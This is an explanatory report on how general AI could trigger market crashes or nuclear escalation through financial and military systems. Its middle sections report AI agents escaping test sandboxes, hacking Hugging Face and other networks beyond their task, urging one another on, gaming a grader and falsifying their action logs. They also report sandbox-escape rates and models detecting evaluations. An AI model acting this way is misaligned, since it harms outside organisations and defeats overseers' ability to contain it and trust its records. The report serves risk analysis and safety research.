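# How a General AI Could Cause Market Crashes and Nuclear Escalation Through Financial and Military Computer Systems

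## What does it mean for an AI to control financial and military systems?

Stock exchanges, payment networks and armed forces all run on computers, and an AI system that could control those computers might cause a financial collapse or push an international crisis towards nuclear war. Security researchers call a detailed account of such a danger a threat model. It describes who or what could do the harm, how, and which safeguards would have to fail. This threat model concerns general AI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of cognitive work, unlike a narrow system that only plays chess or only prices bonds.

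Today's strongest AI agents are early, partial examples of general AI. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as by running code or placing orders. Most current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and reasons and acts by producing text. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, that a traditional algorithm gives the same answer every time it runs, while an LLM can give different answers to the same query. This matters for safety because a trading agent built on an LLM could pass a test and later act differently in the same situation.

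Cyber infrastructure means the networks, software and data centres on which markets, payments, utilities and armed forces depend. Because so much depends on it, a local fault can become a systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads until the whole system stops working. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a power grid or a telecom network. If the AI fails, digital payments and trading platforms stop working too, and the technical fault causes a financial crisis without any mistake by a bank.

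In this report, an AI controls a system to the extent that its outputs decide what the system does. Legal authority is one way for an AI to gain this control, and probably the least dramatic.

### Early statements of the worry

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace concern about AI and global catastrophe back to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) later made the link to markets in *Superintelligence*, drawing lessons about automation from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an afternoon. He noted that simple programs can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and that a program can keep acting on a sensible assumption after it has stopped being true. The remedy may also have to be automatic, since an exchange's pre-installed stop halted the fall too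 quickly for people to have done it.

Bostrom called his discussion of the crash a digression, because the programs involved were not very intelligent and because he thought the threat from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was fundamentally different. The crash is good evidence of how trouble spreads through automated markets, but it is no evidence that an AI would set out to cause trouble.

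*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter by Bostrom, lists the abilities he argued an AI would need to take over the world. They include hacking to steal money and infrastructure, and social manipulation to win human support. He counted an ability only if it substantially exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined. Crashing a market would take far less ability. The guide also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis asked what would follow if a supercomputer were to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, since an elephant has a bigger brain than a mouse but does not run the world.

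Readers of the guide debated a narrower case, in which an AI only trades shares but does so well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. One reader replied that governments would close the electronic markets before they let a single trader become so dominant. This is a fair objection if the AI accumulates wealth slowly, because governments would have time to react, but it is much weaker for a crash that is over in minutes.

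Broader catalogues followed in 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that automation would weaken the trade-off hackers face between attacking many targets and attacking each one well. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* collected several dozen scenarios, including a computer virus with some AI abilities that adapts itself to different kinds of hardware. Most such viruses would have to spread across the globe to threaten civilisation, but one that reached the controls of nuclear weapons would need to affect only a few machines. Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative likelihood of their scenarios to future work, so readers can't use the catalogue to judge which to expect.

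### How a trade travels from order to settlement

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a large block of shares. Its manager sends the order to a broker, whose software checks it against limits on size, price and credit. A second program usually splits the order into small pieces and sends them to the market over minutes or hours to limit price impact, which is how far a given amount of selling moves the price.

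Each piece goes to an exchange, where a program called the matching engine keeps the order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. The engine pairs the incoming sale with the highest bid in well under a thousandth of a second. When the book holds many bids close to the current price, the market has plenty of liquidity, meaning the fund can sell a lot without moving the price much. When there are few bids, the same sale drives the price down. The buyer is often another program. Bostrom noted in 2014 that high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms profit from price movements lasting milliseconds, accounted for more than half of the shares traded on US markets.

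At this point neither shares nor money have changed hands. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and demands collateral in case either side fails to pay. In the last step, settlement, a central depository moves the shares and the banking system moves the cash, normally one business day after the trade for US shares. This delay gives officials a day or so to cancel trades made at machine speed, as they did in 2010 with trades at absurd prices.

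People used to work at more of these points. *Impersonal efficiency and dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a review published by the British government, describes how four decades of automation eliminated the floor brokers and specialists who once handled orders face to face. Mistrust of these middlemen drove the change, much of which made markets more transparent. But a floor broker who received an order that seemed irrational could ask whether the client meant it, and the review finds that informal norms and human judgment eroded as trading was automated.

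### How a nuclear warning travels from sensor to leader

Armed forces have kept far more people involved in decisions than financial markets have. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors and links that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American system, which must meet two competing demands: the weapons must always work when the President orders their use and never work otherwise.

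Infrared satellites normally give the first warning of a missile launch by detecting its heat. Large radars, including ones in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, then look for the missile itself. Planners insist on both because the two rely on different physics, so a fault or trick that fools one should not fool the other. Officers compare the data and hold a series of conferences by secure line, using the first only to decide whether the warning is real. If the evidence grows stronger, the President, the Secretary of Defense and the senior commanders join a missile attack conference.

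In the United States, only the President can order a nuclear strike. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with the war plans, and the President proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the order in a short encrypted message to the submarines, bombers and missile silos. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must confirm each critical step. All of this has to happen within 15 to 30 minutes if the incoming missiles were launched from another continent, or within a few minutes if they were launched from a nearby submarine. The US government deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, before any warhead had landed.

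Official American policy keeps a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated this commitment in 2025 while also promising to use AI to speed up human decisions. The two commitments are formally compatible, but the President's decision depends on information that software already sorts and combines. An AI without access to launch codes could still determine what the President believed was happening. Hays adds that the military is deploying large networks of newer satellites that have not passed the strict certification of the old ones, and that nobody has settled how much weight their data should carry in a warning.

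### Four ways to gain control

The least noticeable way for an AI to gain control is through delegation. A firm lets an AI trade, approve payments or allocate supplies because it does the job well, and gives it more authority as trust grows. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how AI assistants could take over more and more decisions until they effectively run large corporations, without anyone having decided to hand over control.

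An AI can also break in by finding a flaw in the software or stealing a password, and then issue commands as if it were an authorised user. How much it can then control depends on the target. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that automated power grids, drones and weapons would be much easier for a hostile AI to control than equipment that needs human labour. An AI that broke into a trading firm would control a system that buys and sells automatically, but in a missile silo it would still need two officers to turn their keys. NC3 is nevertheless becoming more exposed because digital parts are replacing old analogue ones, and Hays expects weak spots where the two meet.

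If many banks depend on the same AI model, or on a few models with similar training, one error can move all of them in the same direction at once. This can happen without an intrusion and without anyone giving a model authority over the whole system, because each bank delegates only its own decisions. Economists use the term "herding" for many traders making the same trade at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues rank the concentration of AI providers and the uniformity of their models among the most important ways AI could worsen systemic risk, behind only the difficulty of monitoring AI.

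The last way an AI could control these systems is by shaping the beliefs of the people in charge of them. An AI that briefs a minister or summarises intelligence can influence a decision through what it includes and leaves out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that first earns someone's trust and later nudges that person toward one of two options. It adds that persuasion would gain the AI the most where power is concentrated, as in a dictatorship. Nuclear command is similarly concentrated, even in a democracy. The evidence that an AI could persuade leaders this way is thin. The paper cites tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, persuaded about as well as people or better, but those tests don't show that an AI could sway a head of state who has a room full of advisers.

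These ways overlap in practice. An officer who has an AI sort sensor data also lets it influence what the commander believes.

### Three causes behind the same event

This report considers three reasons an AI might do damage: people may misuse it on purpose, it may malfunction, or it may pursue aims that its operators did not intend. These categories simplify Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme, which sorts scenarios largely by whose agency is behind them.

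Misuse or a malfunction could cause the same burst of selling, one that cuts share prices by a tenth in a few minutes. Criminals could set it off by using an AI to hijack a news account and post a false report of an attack. The Future of Life Institute, in an article on researcher Michael Wellman's work, lists hacked accounts of this kind among the known ways to manipulate a market. A malfunctioning program could also cause it by treating heavy trading as a sign of plentiful liquidity and selling faster as buyers disappeared.

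The case of unintended aims is more speculative. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier imagines an AI that has all the world's financial rules and live data and is told only to maximize profit. Such a system might bet on falling prices and then discover that it can make them fall, while still following its instruction exactly.

An exchange official would see much the same thing on the screens whether the cause was a criminal, a faulty program or a badly chosen goal. An emergency brake therefore has to work before anyone knows the cause. Prevention has to address the specific cause, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that most real accidents combine errors at several levels, from missing rules to an inattentive operator. They also allow for harm that no single party causes, such as an arms race in which each side deploys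 untested systems for fear that the other will do so first.

### From access to catastrophe

Whatever the cause, an AI has to get through four steps before it does harm on a large scale. It needs access to a system that matters, by any of the ways above. It must take a harmful action, such as flooding a market with orders or feeding a false track into a warning network. The effect has to spread beyond the place where it began, to other traders or to a rival's forces. And the people and devices meant to stop it must fail to contain it. Written as probabilities, with the bar read as "given", this becomes:

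P(catastrophe) = P(access) × P(action | access) × P(spread | access, action) × P(containment fails | access, action, spread)

If, for illustration, each step had a one in ten chance of happening, the whole chain would have a chance of one in 10,000, so a frightening account of one step is weak evidence about the whole chain. It matters just as much that the chance of each step depends on the steps before it. If the access that let an AI place orders also let it switch off the circuit breaker, the rule that pauses trading when prices move too far, the last factor would rise from one in ten to nearly one, and the total to about one in 1,000. A kill switch, a control that stops an automated system at once, likewise gives very little protection if the system it is meant to stop can access it.

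## How able are today's AI systems to break into and misuse such systems?

An AI's chance of breaking into a bank or military network and doing harm there depends partly on how well it can hack and partly on how it behaves when nobody has told it to attack. A more skilled model is not necessarily more likely to stray from its task, for example by trying every password it finds. Most of the evidence on ability comes from practice networks, but the evidence on behaviour now includes real break-ins.

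### How well AI can hack

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the software and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered much better at both. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to this programme, called Project Glasswing.

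*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.5, was about three months ahead. Anthropic also gave its own models known crashes in the Firefox browser and ran 250 trials with each, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 trials, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, so an ordinary copy of Firefox would be harder to attack.

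Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in AI's ability to find flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on finding them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

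For an attack on a bank or a power company, the ability to exploit published flaws quickly may matter more than the ability to find new ones, because many operators are slow to install fixes. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic needed less than a day and $2,000 of computing to turn a known flaw in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, into full control of a machine.

A single exploit rarely gives an intruder control of a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore builds simulated networks in which an AI has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take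 over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control computers, which run equipment such as pumps and switches. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded on Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and took over the company network in six of ten.

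Both simulations are easier than a real attack because the AI starts inside the network, no security team is looking for it, and it is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests a similar limit for a later OpenAI model. The model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A clearing house is presumably closer to a hardened target than to AISI's practice networks, though some of its smaller suppliers may not be.

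These limits are unlikely to hold for long without better defences. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can no longer measure by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight cap on computing.

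AI has also helped weaken an older form of protection. An RSA key, which can encrypt data or prove that a message is genuine, is safe only while nobody can work out which large prime numbers its maker multiplied together. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when the record was broken twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude.

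The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, which took engineering but no new mathematics. Weis warned that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of these chips. Most current systems use 2,048-bit keys, which are far harder to break, so the danger is to old equipment that nobody has upgraded.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no person had told them to. There are two detailed accounts. METR, a research non-profit, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a longer technical report.

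The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access, and intended each agent to work alone. But the sandboxes could download software through a shared internal server.

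On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began using this server to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found ways to reach the internet through the server. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

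Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent much of their later work learning how the grader operated and how to fool it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents were looking more for clues about the grader than for answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. On either account, the agents attacked another company as a by-product of trying to pass a test. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

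On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' passwords that were already exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. The next day agents began to run their own commands on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. METR estimates that about 700 took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to grow, more than 90% quickly joined.

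The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task. When one agent hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, which is worrying in any system where many copies of one model work side by side.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some internal data and credentials for other services, including the company's messaging platform. They went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached the company's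 products. Along the way, they took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched further attacks from it.

Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% altered some entries, mostly in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader, not the staff, but staff cannot rely on a record that an agent can falsify. METR's percentages are rough because its team had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to sort, and had to leave much of that work to AI tools.

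The attack ended partly by accident. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs stopped, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Meanwhile, other agents gained access to OpenAI's own research network, where by 19 July they had administrator control of a group of machines. An alert about unusual use of credentials finally reached OpenAI's security team that day. OpenAI stopped the tests, linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped running the research model altogether.

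OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving notes for one another on the same server since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying there was no need. When the server failed a week later, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. The leaders in charge of the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

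OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It reports no effect on its customers' data or products, and says the protections on its public systems would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. A bank using a public model would have those protections, but it might also give its agents real passwords and a permanent internet connection, which OpenAI's agents had to obtain for themselves.

### Other unsanctioned attacks

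Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models have attacked real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. These cases are weaker evidence of bad behaviour than the Hugging Face case, because the models had been told their targets were not real, but they are still failures of containment. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

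AISI had its own incident on 28 July 2026, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, to match what a capable human attacker could do. But it had not approved the agents' sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. In September it also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

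Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, that the model was less likely to break out of a sandbox than its predecessors. Anthropic had tested its models in a sandbox that it had weakened on purpose, and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

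Some of the fall from 39% to about 3% may come from models recognising the test. Mythos 5.2's output mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes a separate government test in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Even a true rate of 3% would matter to a firm that runs thousands of agents, although ordinary work should offer fewer opportunities to misbehave than a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses.

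### What attackers do with AI

Criminals and hostile states can use a model for attacks even if it never misbehaves on its own. The companies that build the strongest models try to keep them from attackers. For instance, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. Such limits don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that recent open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. It cautions that open-weight models may not repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump in ability on the same schedule.

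Attackers are already using AI to break into computer systems. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The centre found nothing new in the attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and it judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. In Japan the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the whole increase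 can't be attributed to it.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Of these warnings, this one is the most relevant to this report, but attackers can target a power company for months without reaching the systems that control its equipment.

The security firm VulnCheck also counted more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and credits AI with most of the increase. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. AI does not appear to be making every flaw into a weapon, but defenders still have about 1,400 exploited flaws to deal with, roughly double the number that the same share would have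 given a year earlier.

Repairs also lag behind discoveries. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Until the maintainers repair a flaw and users install the update, an attacker who finds it independently can still use it.

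### From entering a network to running it

Some of the most important systems are hard to break into. A remote attacker cannot reach a computer with no internet connection, and old analogue equipment has no software to hack. Either protection can be weaker than it looks. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, but they escaped through a server it had left connected so that they could install software. Banks and armed forces also need to update their isolated machines, and an attack can arrive with the updates. Old digital equipment is more vulnerable than old analogue equipment because its maker may have stopped repairing it and its encryption keys may be too short.

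After breaking into a system, an intruder also has to know how to misuse it. Administrator access to a bank's computers doesn't by itself produce a payment that passes the bank's checks, and an intruder would still face the settlement delay in share trading or the two-person rule in a missile silo. The Hugging Face attackers moved through the network very quickly but often worked together badly. Some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. AISI's "Cooling Tower" result is some evidence that AI systems can misuse industrial equipment after breaking in, but the test was a simulation with nobody on duty to take back control.

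The gap also protects much better against false orders than against outages, because disabling a system takes far less knowledge than running it. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's agents knocked out the company's software server simply by using it too heavily.

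## How can automated trading turn a small shock into a crash?

A trader can cause a crash without hacking into anything or meaning to. On 6 May 2010, a fund company helped set off the Flash Crash by selling to protect itself against falling share prices. At its lowest that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies was down 998.5 points, or about 9%. It had lost about 600 of those points in five minutes, according to the AI Incident Database's *2010 Flash Crash*.

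### The Flash Crash, step by step

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly reconstructed the events of 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their findings, which were released on 30 September 2010.

Worries about Greek government debt had been pushing prices down since the morning, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A seller gains if the index falls, so the sale would offset losses on the shares the company owned. The order was worth about $4.1 billion and would make the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

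The company gave the order to a program that was set to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly they sold. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. This rule limits price impact only while heavy trading means that many people want to buy, which stopped being true on 6 May.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, which keep their holdings small, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. The regulators found that in one 14-second period just before the low, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so Waddell & Reed's program kept selling. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the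 start of the day.

The fall reached individual shares through traders who profit from small price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, or a fund that holds them, which moved the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges. Falling prices there triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell a share once it drops to a set price, and few buyers were left. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016). The one-cent price was possible because some dealers posted token bids they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

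An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange had already paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Traders could place and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. But more than three minutes after the pause, Accenture's share price fell to one cent, so steadying the futures market did not immediately stop the disruption in connected markets.

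### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, defended its market and the seller the day after the regulators published their findings. It pointed out that Waddell & Reed's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading. The firm made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

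These figures don't rule out the order as a cause of the crash, because share of trading volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. It is more useful to compare the order with the number of contracts short-term traders were willing to hold. In the paper *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini account and found that these traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts net over four days. The 35,000 contracts that Waddell & Reed sold during the fall alone were almost six times that, so longer-term buyers had to take most of them within 13 minutes.

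Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fastest traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. None of their programs had malfunctioned, but their usual trading did nothing to stop the fall. The study is not fully independent support for the regulators, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the regulators had relied partly on an early version of their paper.

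CME Group is more convincing about where the damage was worst. It calculates that, near the height of the crash, the range of E-mini prices was as little as a fifth as wide as that of the main fund tracking the same index. The stock market, where trading is split among many exchanges, seems to have run out of buyers more completely than the futures market, where the fall began.

In 2015 the US authorities blamed a second seller, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would think prices were about to fall. This practice is known as spoofing. CFTC (2015) alleged that he put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market just before the crash and made more than $40 million from E-mini trading in five years.

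Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. He also accepted a civil order. According to its findings in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, only 81 contracts traded, and the orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, but he received only a year of home detention because he had helped prosecutors find other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

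Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, but not causing the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40 New York time, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the settlement, tested whether large orders as far from the current price as his predict later price movements, and found little or no relationship. They thought it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash and agreed with the regulators' original explanation. They could not rule out that some programs reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals those programs used.

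The researchers also questioned whether the five-second pause had ended the crash. Reports of trades in the large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, and returned when they could see which prices to ignore. But the delays could equally have been merely a result of frantic trading, and the researchers called the finding preliminary.

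If Sarao's orders were decisive in the 2010 flash crash, one person with modified trading software could deliberately cause a crash from home. The evidence points more strongly to Waddell & Reed's multibillion-dollar order, which arrived when the market was already short of buyers. An attacker, whether a person or an AI, would therefore need a lot of money or good timing, and probably both.

### Faulty software at Knight Capital

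Waddell & Reed's program followed its users' instructions. On 1 August 2012, however, the brokerage Knight Capital lost control of a trading program and lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an incomplete software update turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned it on. The old function had once counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

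Knight's staff could have caught the fault before the market opened, because an internal system had sent them 97 e-mails mentioning an error. Nobody had designed those e-mails as alarms, and the staff did not act on them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Then the technology team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too and made the problem worse.

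Knight made more than half of all trades in 37 stocks while their prices moved by more than 10%. The wider market held up, probably because Knight was mistakenly buying as well as selling. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and having sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. If the fault had produced only sell orders, it could have put more than $6 billion of shares on the market, well above the value of Waddell & Reed's order.

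Knight paid a $12 million penalty under a settlement that the SEC (2013) announced. A group of investors had already saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, as Finextra reports.

### False news

False information can also set off a wave of selling, even when all the trading software works as intended. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility (Common Dreams, 2013).

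The Dow fell from about 14,697 to 14,549 between 1:08 and 1:10 p.m. and had rebounded by 1:13, as Silverstein reports in *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (2013). Oil prices also fell, and investors moved money into US government bonds. At 1:12 Associated Press (2013) said that hackers had taken over its account and that the report was false.

Many news outlets repeated a Reuters estimate that the hoax had cut the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. International Business Times explains that this was 0.93% of the index's value of about $14.6 trillion. The estimate applies the lowest prices to every share in the index, although investors sold only a small fraction of them in those few minutes. The people who actually lost money were those who sold near the bottom, and other traders gained what they lost.

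Such a hoax can work without high-speed trading. On 25 August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who was losing money on a bet against shares in the technology company Emulex, sent a fake press release through a news service where he had worked. It announced that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. News organisations repeated the story, and the shares fell from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. They recovered most of the loss that day after Emulex denied the report, but Jakob had already made about $240,000. Faster trading mainly leaves less time to check a story before prices move.

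### How forced selling feeds on itself

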